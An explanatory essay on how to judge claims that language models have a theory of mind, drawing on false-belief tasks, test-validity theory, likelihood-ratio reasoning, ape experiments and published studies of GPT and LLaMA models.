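# What Counts as Evidence That a Language Model Has a Theory of Mind

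## What does it mean to say that a language model has a theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict and explain what they do. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. In the 2020s researchers began to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have it as well, and they still disagree. Much of the disagreement starts from little stories of this kind:

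Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back. Where is the marble? Where will Sally look for it?

The correct answers are that the marble is in the box and that Sally will look in the basket. The question about the marble only checks that the listener has followed the story, while the question about Sally tests whether the listener takes her belief into account. *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) points out that a child who answers "the basket" cannot simply be reporting where the marble is. Children above the age of four usually give that answer, and younger children usually say "the box".

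### Where the term and the tests come from

The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They defined an individual as having one if it "imputes mental states to himself and to others", such as wanting, knowing, believing, guessing or pretending. They called this a theory because nobody can observe a belief or an intention directly, so ascribing one is always an inference, and because these inferences yield predictions about what others will do. Premack later described the question as whether the ape uses these states to "predict and explain" another's behaviour (quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes*, 2001).

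The definition does not require the inferences to be right. Premack and Woodruff set aside whether a chimpanzee's theory was accurate or complete, because they thought those questions were too hard to test at the time. A man who constantly misjudges his friends' motives still has a theory of mind in their sense, though a poor one.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short films of a human actor in a cage struggling to get bananas that were out of reach. After each film she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as stepping onto a box or reaching out with a rod. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that she saw the actor as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them, but they also considered three others. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects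 in the film, though they ruled this out because every scene contained every object. She might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own attempts to reach things. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. They conceded that this experiment, the first test of theory of mind, could not settle which of the remaining explanations was right.

None of Sarah's banana films depended on the actor having a mistaken belief. A story about a mistaken belief is more useful because the character thinks something that the listener knows is false. Wimmer and Perner built such a test for children in 1983. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reproduces, children between three and nine saw a character put an object in one place and then saw the object move elsewhere while the character was away. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and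 Frith simplified the task in 1985 to give to autistic children, and their version is the story of Sally and Anne. Psychologists call this kind of test the unexpected-transfer or change-of-location task.

The other classic type is the unexpected-contents task, in which a box does not contain what it is supposed to contain (Buttelmann, 2014). *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) quotes a text version that Kosinski gave to language models in a much-discussed study. A bag holds popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label and believes that the bag holds chocolate. Unlike Sally's belief, which was once true, Sam's was wrong from the start because the label misled her. Psychologists call both types false-belief tasks because the right answer depends on the character's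 mistaken belief.

The results with children are unusually solid. In *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*, Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015) cite a meta-analysis of 178 studies and more than 4,000 children in which the pattern held across countries and variations of the task. It took more work to establish what the younger children's failure means. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), Perner, Leekam and Wimmer tested the idea that three-year-olds lack the concept of a false belief against three more ordinary explanations: they forget the facts of the story, they do not know what one would normally expect to find, or they misunderstand the question.

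Theory of mind covers more than false beliefs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses a scheme from developmental psychology with seven categories: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication such as irony and white lies. A child or a language model could be good at some of these and bad at others.

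### Beliefs about beliefs

Mental states can be about other mental states. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) explains that the order of a task is the number of nested mental states it involves. "The marble is in the box" has order zero because it describes only the world. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first-order, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second-order.

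A small change turns the Sally story into a second-order task. Sally peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her. The question is now where Anne thinks Sally will look. Braüner and colleagues reason that Sally at first believes the marble is in the basket, and Anne knows this. Peeking changes Sally's belief, but Anne has learned nothing that would change her belief about Sally. Anne therefore still expects Sally to look in the basket, although Sally knows the marble has moved.

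The argument depends on what Braüner and colleagues call the principle of inertia: a belief lasts until the believer gets information to the contrary. In the ordinary Sally story, the listener applies this principle to Sally. In the keyhole story, the listener has to see that *Anne* is applying it to Sally, so the harder reasoning contains all of the simpler reasoning.

According to Blackburn and colleagues, children typically pass second-order tasks between five and seven. Psychologists disagree about why they need the extra time. Some think children already have the concept and only need more memory and processing power to handle a longer chain. Others think they have to learn something new, that beliefs can be about beliefs. Premack and Woodruff reckoned that about four layers are enough to make even adults uncomfortable.

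### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives each word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The program is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text from the web, adjusting the numbers so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a second stage that often follows, called reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning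 to write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The written steps can show how a model reached an answer, although de Haan and colleagues warn that they do not always include the reasoning that produced it.

### The same answers or the same process

Suppose a language model answers "the basket". Hu and colleagues argue that researchers often misunderstand each other about whether it has done what a person does, because "having" a theory of mind can mean two things. They use notation to separate the two meanings. *A* is the behaviour a person observes, *M* is the mental state they infer from it, and *f* is the process in their head that leads from *A* to *M*. Given the same input, a model produces its own output, *M′*, through its own process, *f′*.

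Behaviour matching means that the model attributes the same beliefs and desires as people do (*M* = *M′*). Computation matching means that it arrives at its attributions by the same kind of process (*f* = *f′*).

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between behaviour matching and computation matching with a program that stores pairs of numbers together with their products. Whenever the program meets a pair it lacks, someone adds the right answer to the table. If only a limited set of numbers comes up, the program will eventually answer everything correctly. It can then multiply by the standard of behaviour matching, but not by the standard of computation matching, because it only looks answers up and its score improved because the table grew. Hu and colleagues add that people sometimes use lookup tables too. Most adults, for example, recall seven times eight instead of working it out.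 Matching the human process therefore means matching whatever people actually do, which may be less elegant than the textbook method.

Another of their examples is the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of an animal or a child and watches whether it touches its own forehead on seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would be equally odd to conclude that the robot recognises itself or that we can learn nothing about children from the test.

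There is a narrower reading still, and it takes the word "theory" seriously. On this reading a model has a theory of mind only if it uses the same process as people *and* that process consists in having a theory of how mental states lead to actions and running the theory backwards. Run forwards, the theory gives predictions: if Sally wants her marble and thinks it is in the basket, she will go to the basket. Run backwards, it gives explanations. Sally walks to the basket, and the observer asks which combination of beliefs and desires would most likely have sent her there. Some researchers express this as Bayesian inference:

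P(*M* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*)

The probability of a mental state given an action depends on how likely that state was to lead to the action and how plausible the state was beforehand. If she goes to the basket, "she wants the marble and thinks it is in the basket" is a good explanation because it is plausible beforehand and would lead her there. "She wants the marble and thinks it is in the box" is a poor one, since she would then have gone to the box.

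People may not work like this. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, outlines the main alternatives. On simulation accounts, people imagine themselves in another person's position, with that person's beliefs and desires, and work out what they would do. On modular accounts, a specialised part of the brain does the job. Hu and colleagues also mention the possibility that people sometimes go straight from visible features of behaviour to a mental label, without using a theory. If people mostly simulate, no model could satisfy the narrowest reading, because the process it would have to share with people would not be a theory.

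These readings are nested. A system that shares people's theory also shares their process, and a system that shares their process should give their answers. The reverse does not hold, as the lookup table shows. Computation matching is also hard to define in practice. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what would count as "the same" process when one is a pattern of activity spread across a network and the other may be a description in symbols.

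They still think research should aim at the process. De Haan and colleagues take the opposite approach in their own experiments and treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. They need not accept a single right answer as enough to show the skill, because they think a shallow grasp of the principle will show in the model's other responses.

### Six things the sentence can mean

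Behaviour and process are still rather broad categories, and the field has no agreed definition of theory of mind. Cuzzolin complains that researchers have been "shooting in the dark", building partial models of something nobody had defined. It helps to specify what someone might be claiming when they say that a language model has a theory of mind.

Suppose that an office has moved a meeting from room 4 to room 9, and that Tom, who means to attend, has not opened the message about it. A person who says that a language model has a theory of mind could be making any of these claims:

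- The answer claim: the model gives the answers that people give on known tests. When it gets a standard false-belief story about Tom and the two rooms, it answers that he will go to room 4.
- The robustness claim: the answers stay right when wording, details or structure change. The model still gets it right when the meeting becomes a dentist's appointment, and it switches to room 9 if the story adds that a colleague told Tom the news in the lift.
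- The consistency claim: the model's predictions of actions and its inferences of mental states fit one account of how minds produce behaviour. If it predicts that Tom will walk to room 4 because he thinks the meeting is there, then on reading that Tom walked to room 4 for the meeting, it infers that he thought so.
- The use claim: the model chooses its own actions in the light of what it infers about others. While managing Tom's calendar, it sends him a reminder with the new room number, though nobody has asked it what Tom believes.
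- The representation claim: the model holds internal states that stand for others' mental states and that cause its answers. Some pattern of activity in the network stands for "Tom thinks it is room 4", and an engineer who replaces it with the pattern for "Tom thinks it is room 9" changes the answer.
- The reliability claim: in real use the model reads people accurately enough, and with fitting confidence, for the purpose at hand. From the real Tom's messages it is usually right about whether he has heard of the move, and it expresses doubt when the messages leave the question open.

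A system can satisfy a claim further down the list without satisfying one further up. A poker program may satisfy the use claim by estimating what its opponent thinks the program is holding and bluffing accordingly, yet be unable to answer any question about Sally because it does not process text. A call centre might have a program that spots angry customers by counting capital letters and the word "still". If it is accurate enough for deciding which calls a manager should take, and its confidence scores match how often it is right, it meets the reliability claim for that job, even though nothing inside it represents anger as a state of mind. A language model could also have an internal state that tracks Tom's belief and drives its answers, but still go wrong on an altered story because it misreads one word and tracks the wrong belief.

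*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2025) distinguishes predicting what another agent will do from adapting to that agent, and argues that being good at one does not imply being good at the other.

None of the six claims depends on whether the model has conscious experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of whether passing a false-belief test amounts to theory of mind from the question of whether a model that responds with empathy feels anything. The claims also don't require the model to work as people do, so it could in principle satisfy all six through a process quite unlike the human one. Whether it would then have a theory of mind depends on whether the speaker meant the ability or the human way of exercising it.

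## When does a test result count as evidence of a mental capacity?

Sarah the chimpanzee chose the correct photograph in 21 of 24 trials. An animal guessing between two photographs would do that well about once in 7,000 attempts at the test, so her result is strong evidence that she wasn't guessing. But it doesn't help rule out the idea that she was completing a familiar sequence, because that habit would have led her to the same photographs.

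A test result supports a mental capacity to the extent that the result is more likely if the subject has the capacity than if it doesn't. People tend to ask whether an ape with a theory of mind would have chosen as Sarah did, and forget to ask how likely an ape without one would be to make the same choices.

### The rule in numbers

The comparison has an exact form, which follows from the same theorem as the Bayesian formula for explaining Sally's walk to the basket:

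posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 20% chance, for example, is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The prior odds are the odds that the model has the capacity before anyone sees the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the capacity, divided by the probability of that result if it lacks it. Even an impressive result leaves the odds unchanged when the ratio is one.

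Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a language model can track what characters believe. (All numbers in this example are invented.) She first tests it on the Sally and Anne story in its usual wording. A model with the capacity would pass 90% of the time. A model without it would still pass 80% of the time, because the story and its answer appear so often in the training text. A pass is therefore very weak evidence of the capacity. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.28 and the probability from 20% to 22%.

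A new story would provide better evidence if a researcher wrote it so that a model couldn't get the right answer from memory or familiar word patterns. She might also try a hard variant of a well-known story, with extra characters and a physical puzzle, that even a model with a theory of mind would fail half the time.

| Result (invented numbers) | Probability with the capacity | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | The 20% becomes |
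|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a familiar item | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| Passes a new, controlled item | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Fails a hard, altered item | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 12% |

Failing the hard item lowers the researcher's probability that the model has the capacity only from 20% to 12%, but passing it would have raised that probability to 56%, because a model without the capacity would pass just one time in ten. Failing the new, controlled item would have lowered her probability much further, to below 3%.

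Now suppose she turns the familiar story into twenty, changing details such as Sally to Emma and the marble to a coin, and the model passes them all. The nineteen extra passes add little evidence, because a model that got the first story right by recalling the answer will get the others right in the same way. After the first pass, the rest are nearly certain whether or not the model has the capacity. If each further pass has a probability of 99% with the capacity and 98% without it, all twenty together raise her probability that the model has the capacity from 20% to 25%. If she treated the passes as independent, she would raise 1.125 to the twentieth power, get about 10.5, and wrongly conclude that the probability is 73%. Running one story a thousand times would also add little evidence. She needs a story on which recall would give the wrong answer.

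To measure these probabilities for a real test, researchers would need models that they already knew to have or lack the capacity, and if they could tell that, they would hardly need the test. They therefore have to rely on judgement for these probabilities, as they do for the prior. But the rule still helps identify the main question about a high score, which is how often a model without the capacity would have got it.

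### What a test is valid for

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people long before anyone tested a language model. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can compare their scores with their later job performance. No such check exists for an attribute like proneness to anxiety, because no other measure is clearly the right one to compare the scores with. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to validate a test without such a check. They used the term "construct" for an attribute that psychologists postulate to explain test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct in the population tested.

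Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would be upset too. The psychologist therefore looks for cases where the two explanations predict different results. If students who score high also strike their friends as tense, and the scores don't correlate with social class or career plans, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to predictions about similar ones. By that standard, passing the twenty versions of the Sally test is weaker evidence than passing twenty very different tests.

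A prediction may fail for any of three reasons. The test may not measure the capacity it is meant to measure, the theory linking that capacity to the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. Suppose a language model correctly says that Tom has not heard about the new meeting room, but then fails to tell him. Perhaps its answer did not reflect an ability to track beliefs. Perhaps it did, but the researcher was wrong to think that anyone who can track beliefs will act on them. Or perhaps the instructions did not make it clear that the model was allowed to send messages.

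Cronbach and Meehl also pass on the point that a test still measures something about pupils' thinking if coaching raises their scores and also improves their thinking in school. If coaching raises only the scores, the test has poor validity as a measure of how well they think. A developer who has trained a model on false-belief stories could similarly check whether the model also gets better at handling misunderstandings that look nothing like the stories.

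So calling a test "valid" is imprecise. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, adds that a score depends on who is responding as well as on the items, so experiments are needed to find out whether its meaning carries over from one population to another. The professional standards for testing in the United States now take a similar view, defining validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for the proposed uses (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*).

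Even among people, a test of theory of mind can work better in one group than another. In the Hinting Task, people say what a character really meant by an indirect remark. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* pools studies of how well the items in such tests agree with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The Hinting Task reached 0.71 among people with schizophrenia but only 0.55 in nonclinical groups. A language model differs from both groups much more than they differ from each other, and it was trained on more stories than any child has read. Decades of results with children therefore do not establish what the Sally story measures in a model.

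Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that more ambitious claims need more support. A score can support the claim that a model gives the usual answers to a particular set of stories, but the claim that the model holds an internal state standing for Sally's belief, and that this state causes the answer, needs evidence that no score can provide. Kane also separates interpreting a score from using it, and support for the interpretation does not by itself support the use. A company could have strong evidence that its model tracks beliefs in stories but no grounds for letting it judge which customers have misunderstood their contracts.

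Messick describes two ways a score can be distorted by something other than what the test is meant to measure. One is irrelevant difficulty, as when a history exam has such dense questions that good historians who read slowly do badly. The other is irrelevant easiness, as when a musician in a sight-reading test is given a piece she has practised for years. In terms of the likelihood ratio, irrelevant difficulty makes a test-taker who has the capacity more likely to fail, and irrelevant easiness makes one who lacks it more likely to pass. A test with a famous plot and a confusing question can present a language model with both.

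### Knowing something and showing it

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given task. Irrelevant difficulties in a task can make performance fall short of competence. For example, an English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how the verb works.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes two cases in which researchers removed an obstacle that might have hidden an ability, with opposite results. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about falling, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed them short scenes and timed how long they looked, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air, which suggests that they did know about falling. Similarly, a chimpanzee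 raised among people may fail to speak only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Since removing the obstacle had not helped, it became more reasonable to think that he lacked the ability.

The babies' obstacle was an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires besides the capacity of interest. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain that a test with fewer such demands is purer, which is not the same as easier. For example, using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the same sums in a story about shopping adds a demand for reading.

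Hu and Frank tested 13 language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same abilities in more and less demanding formats. For instance, they tested whether a model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the more demanding format, they asked it which of two sentences was more correct. In the less demanding one, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. In another comparison, the model either had to write out the answer to a reasoning puzzle or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

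The demanding formats generally produced lower scores, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. A statistical test supported this link with size for three of the four abilities, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia family of models mostly showed no such trend. Hu and Frank also tested one model on two of the abilities at ten stages of its training, and the less demanding format revealed each ability earlier.

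None of the four abilities was theory of mind, and the models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, so we can't assume the gap is the same size when current models answer false-belief questions about Sally. The finding shows that a weak model's failure may reflect the test's format. It is also a reason to be careful with claims that an ability "emerges" at a certain model size, because the ability might have appeared in a smaller model on a test with fewer auxiliary demands.

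If every failure can be blamed on auxiliary demands, no result can count against the capacity. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state a test's auxiliary demands beforehand and include control questions that have the same demands but do not involve mental states. If a model fails the controls too, its failure on the test is little evidence about whether it can reason about mental states. If it passes the controls and fails only the questions about beliefs, auxiliary demands no longer explain the failure.

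They also recommend giving the same items to people, who researchers often assume would get everything right. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability.

It is sometimes unclear which demands are auxiliary. Messick's example is a mathematics test that requires pupils to explain their reasoning. Skill at explaining is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure mathematical knowledge, but part of the target if it is meant to measure a broader kind of mathematical power. Keeping track of who was in the room when the marble moved raises the same problem. One researcher may call it ordinary memory, while another may consider it an important part of mind-reading.

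### Do the tests require mind-reading at all?

*What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (Quesque and Rossetti, 2020) reviewed the classic tests of theory of mind and concluded that most of them can be passed without representing another person's mental state.

One proposal sets two criteria for a theory-of-mind test. The mentalizing criterion requires that a person can pass only by attributing a mental state to someone, not through a simpler process. The non-merging criterion requires that passing also depend on keeping the other's mental state separate from one's own. A test in which Sally watches Anne move the marble would fail the second criterion, because a child could say where Sally will look just by saying where the marble is.

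*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that false-belief tasks meet both criteria, but the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test does not. In that test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. They may do well by recognising and sorting expressions, just as someone can learn to label a frown "angry" without considering what anyone believes.

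Quesque and Rossetti were writing about human participants, and whether a task requires a capacity depends on whether the test-taker could reach the answer another way. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. Asked where Anne will look, a language model might answer "the kitchen" because text about forks so often mentions kitchens. Researchers could detect this by starting the fork in the bedroom, so that the same association would lead to the wrong answer. The non-merging criterion is easier to apply to language models. It isn't clear that a model has beliefs of its own to keep apart from Anne's, but researchers can ask it where the fork really is and check that its answer differs from its answer about where Anne will look.

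### Mind-readers and behaviour-readers

The false-belief test came out of an argument about what Sarah's choices showed. In a 1978 reply to Premack and Woodruff, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed to children at a Punch and Judy show. Punch is about to throw a box over a cliff, believing that Judy is inside, and the children squeal with delight because they saw her climb out while his back was turned. A child who tracked only the facts would see a puppet with an empty box and have no reason to squeal. Other philosophers made similar suggestions in the same discussion, and Wimmer and Perner's story for children has the same structure.

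For years, experiments found no reliable sign that chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans could pass tests of this kind (Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017, *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*). Then Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tried a less demanding method, showing apes films and tracking their eyes. The apes looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object to be, although the apes themselves knew it was gone.

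Even so, an ape could do this by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues raised this objection against all research on theory of mind in animals. A mind-reading ape must work out a person's belief from cues such as where he was standing and which way he was facing. But a second ape could learn to predict what he will do directly from those cues, without working out his belief. Both apes would expect the same behaviour, so evidence of what they expect has a likelihood ratio of one. Many researchers then favour the rule because of Morgan's canon, the maxim that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain what it does.

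Experiments that escape the objection are surprisingly hard to design. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes one in which a person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzee ordinarily hurried to that bucket, but it stayed put for longer if a walkie-talkie had just called from the same direction, presumably because it took the person to be going for the walkie-talkie. The person's movement was the same both times, which suggests that the chimpanzee was responding to the goal behind it. But the chimpanzee could hear the call, and the rule "people go towards a noise" would have led to the same behaviour.

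In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a solution to this problem, which became known as the goggles test. An animal first learns for itself whether it can see through an unfamiliar pair of goggles, then watches someone else wearing them. If see-through and opaque goggles look alike from outside, the animal can work out what the wearer sees only from its own experience with the goggles.

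In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) ran a version with 47 apes and a cloth screen in place of goggles. An experimenter spent about five minutes moving food and other objects behind the screen in front of each ape, and repeated this briefly on the day of the test. The cloth was see-through from close up for 24 of the apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two screens looked identical from a distance.

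Every ape then watched the same film. A man sees someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then ducks behind the screen. While he is there, the costumed character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that knows the screen as opaque should expect him to go for the first box, because he cannot know that the object has moved. But if the ape knows the screen as see-through, it should expect nothing in particular, because the man will have seen that both boxes are empty.

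Kano and colleagues measured where the apes looked during those six seconds. The groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, but they did differ in total looking time. The apes who knew the screen as opaque looked longer at the first box, and the others showed no preference. If the apes' experience with the screen had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have come up about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). The comparison includes only 30 apes, 13 from the opaque group and 17 from the other, because the remaining 17 looked at neither box. One positive result out of two measures, in 30 animals, is moderate evidence at best. Kano and colleagues reply that looking time has been the more consistent measure in studies with people too, and that the apes in the opaque group did what apes had done in their earlier experiment. Attempts to repeat this version of the story with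 human infants and adults have mostly failed.

Heyes had criticised a similar experiment with 18-month-old infants, arguing that those who had worn a see-through blindfold might have been less distracted by it and so followed the story better. Kano and colleagues checked for this and found that the two groups of apes had watched the crucial events equally closely.

A harder objection to answer is that the behaviour rule can be extended to fit the result. Perhaps the apes had learned whether the screen blocks a line of sight, and then applied the rule that people search where they last had a clear line of sight to the object. This rule doesn't refer to any inner experience of seeing, yet it predicts the same looks. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot exclude it. The result therefore counts against the simple rule, which predicts no difference between groups who saw the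 same film, but has a likelihood ratio of about one against the more elaborate rule. They also leave open whether the apes attribute real beliefs or only a record of where a person last came across an object. They suggest testing this with false beliefs about what an object is, which a record of places would not help the apes predict.

*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs in a similar test did not use their own experience to work out what someone else could see. Chimpanzees did not beg more from a person in a see-through mask than from one in an opaque mask, but they passed when the task was to steal food from a rival behind a screen. Either they were not interested enough in the masks, or the screen result has some explanation other than understanding what the rival could see.

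### A goggles test for a language model

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) lists several recent proposals to test AI with methods from animal psychology. Screens and blindfolds can't be used to test a model that works in text, but the logic of the goggles test might still apply. In a text version, the final story would have to be word-for-word the same in both conditions, and the right answer would have to depend on something the model found out earlier about an unfamiliar obstacle.

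A messaging tool could serve as the obstacle. In one condition, the tool delivers every message to the model in full. In the other, it silently drops everything after the first line, and the model discovers this by using it. The model then reads that Anne has written to Tom with the same tool. She writes in the first line that the meeting is about the budget, and in the third that it has moved from room 4 to room 9. The model is asked where Tom will go. If it applies its own experience of the tool to Tom, it should answer room 9 in the first condition and room 4 in the second. The story is worded the same way in both conditions, so its wording could not produce the difference.

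The researcher could ask further questions to check whether auxiliary demands explain a wrong answer. She could ask which lines reached the model itself, to check that it had noticed the fault. She could also ask what a printer connected to the tool would print. If the model is right about the printer but wrong about Tom, it understands how the tool works and its difficulty is in reasoning about Tom.

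If a model is right about both, the line-of-sight objection applies again, because the model might be tracking where text goes without attributing any beliefs. To distinguish the two, we need a case where people and printers behave differently. Unlike a printer, Tom may ring Anne to ask what else she wrote if he knows that the tool cuts messages short.

The test would still be weaker than the apes' version in one respect. Kano and colleagues knew that their apes had never seen anyone else use the screen. A language model has read many stories about lost letters and people who missed the news, so an invented tool does not guarantee that the reasoning is new to the model. Researchers could at least search the training text of models whose developers publish it, such as Pythia and OLMo.

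## What does success on well-known tests show?

Sarıtaş and colleagues found in their review that most studies of theory of mind in language models have used false-belief stories, and most have tested OpenAI's GPT models. The models often score as well as people do. These scores are weaker evidence of a theory of mind if a model could have got them without one.

### Forty stories and their controls

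The best-known positive result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski; preprint 2023, journal version 2024). Kosinski assumed that the models' training data included the classic stories, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new ones. Half were about unexpected contents, like Sam's bag of popcorn, and half were about unexpected transfers, like Sally's marble.

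A model could get Sam's story right by repeating whatever the label says, or by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. To catch this, Kosinski added three true-belief controls to each story, versions in which the character is not mistaken. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. In another, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin phones to tell her the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions, which made eight. For each version, the model had to complete one sentence about what was in the bag and one about what Sam believed. It solved the task only if it got all 16 right. A model that chose between the two snacks at random would do so about once in 65,000 attempts.

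Kosinski tested eleven models. The small and early ones solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, including 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in the large meta-analysis of studies with children. The comparison holds GPT-4 to a stricter standard, because it had to give 16 correct answers to pass a task, and studies with children seldom require so many. If its mistakes were independent, GPT-4 would need to get about 98% of the individual answers right to solve 75% of the tasks (0.982 to the sixteenth power is 0.75).

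Similar arithmetic makes the older model's result harder to interpret. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks before Kosinski added the controls and 20% afterwards. He takes such drops as a sign that older models relied on superficial patterns. They may have, but the controls also quadrupled the number of answers a model had to get right to solve a task. A model that made scattered mistakes at a constant rate would have dropped from 60% to about 13% (0.6 to the fourth power). To distinguish superficial patterns from scattered mistakes, we would need to know whether the mistakes were concentrated in the versions where the character is right.

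GPT-4's score is difficult to explain by a simple shortcut. A model that always repeated the label would fail when Sam has looked inside, and one that always assumed she was wrong would fail all three controls. But a model could pass every version with a longer rule, giving the label's word unless the story mentions that Sam looked inside or that someone told her the contents. This resembles the line-of-sight rule that Kano and colleagues could not exclude for their apes.

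The label still seemed to influence GPT-4's answers somewhat. Kosinski had GPT-4 complete the sentence about Sam's belief 1,000 times for the version in which she looks inside. It wrote "chocolate" in 11.5% of the completions, although she had just seen the popcorn.

### Five tests and a misleading failure

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used a wider set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. In 2023 they gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight LLaMA2-70B. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test for comparison. Four of the tests were already in print, so the researchers wrote new items for those four, keeping the logic but changing the content.

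The people and all three models were close to perfect on the false-belief stories. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, the Hinting Task and the Strange Stories, which ask why a character says something that isn't literally true. GPT-3.5 matched people on the Hinting Task and the Strange Stories but did worse on irony. LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on all three of these tests.

The faux pas test produced the opposite ranking. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The test-taker has to say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong, while LLaMA2-70B did better than people.

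Strachan and colleagues looked at what the GPT models wrote. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew. Nearly all of the errors were statements that the story didn't give enough information to be sure, which is strictly true. So they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 got every item right. It could evidently draw the inference, but its answers to the original question didn't commit to it. They suggest that this caution came from OpenAI's training against unfounded statements.

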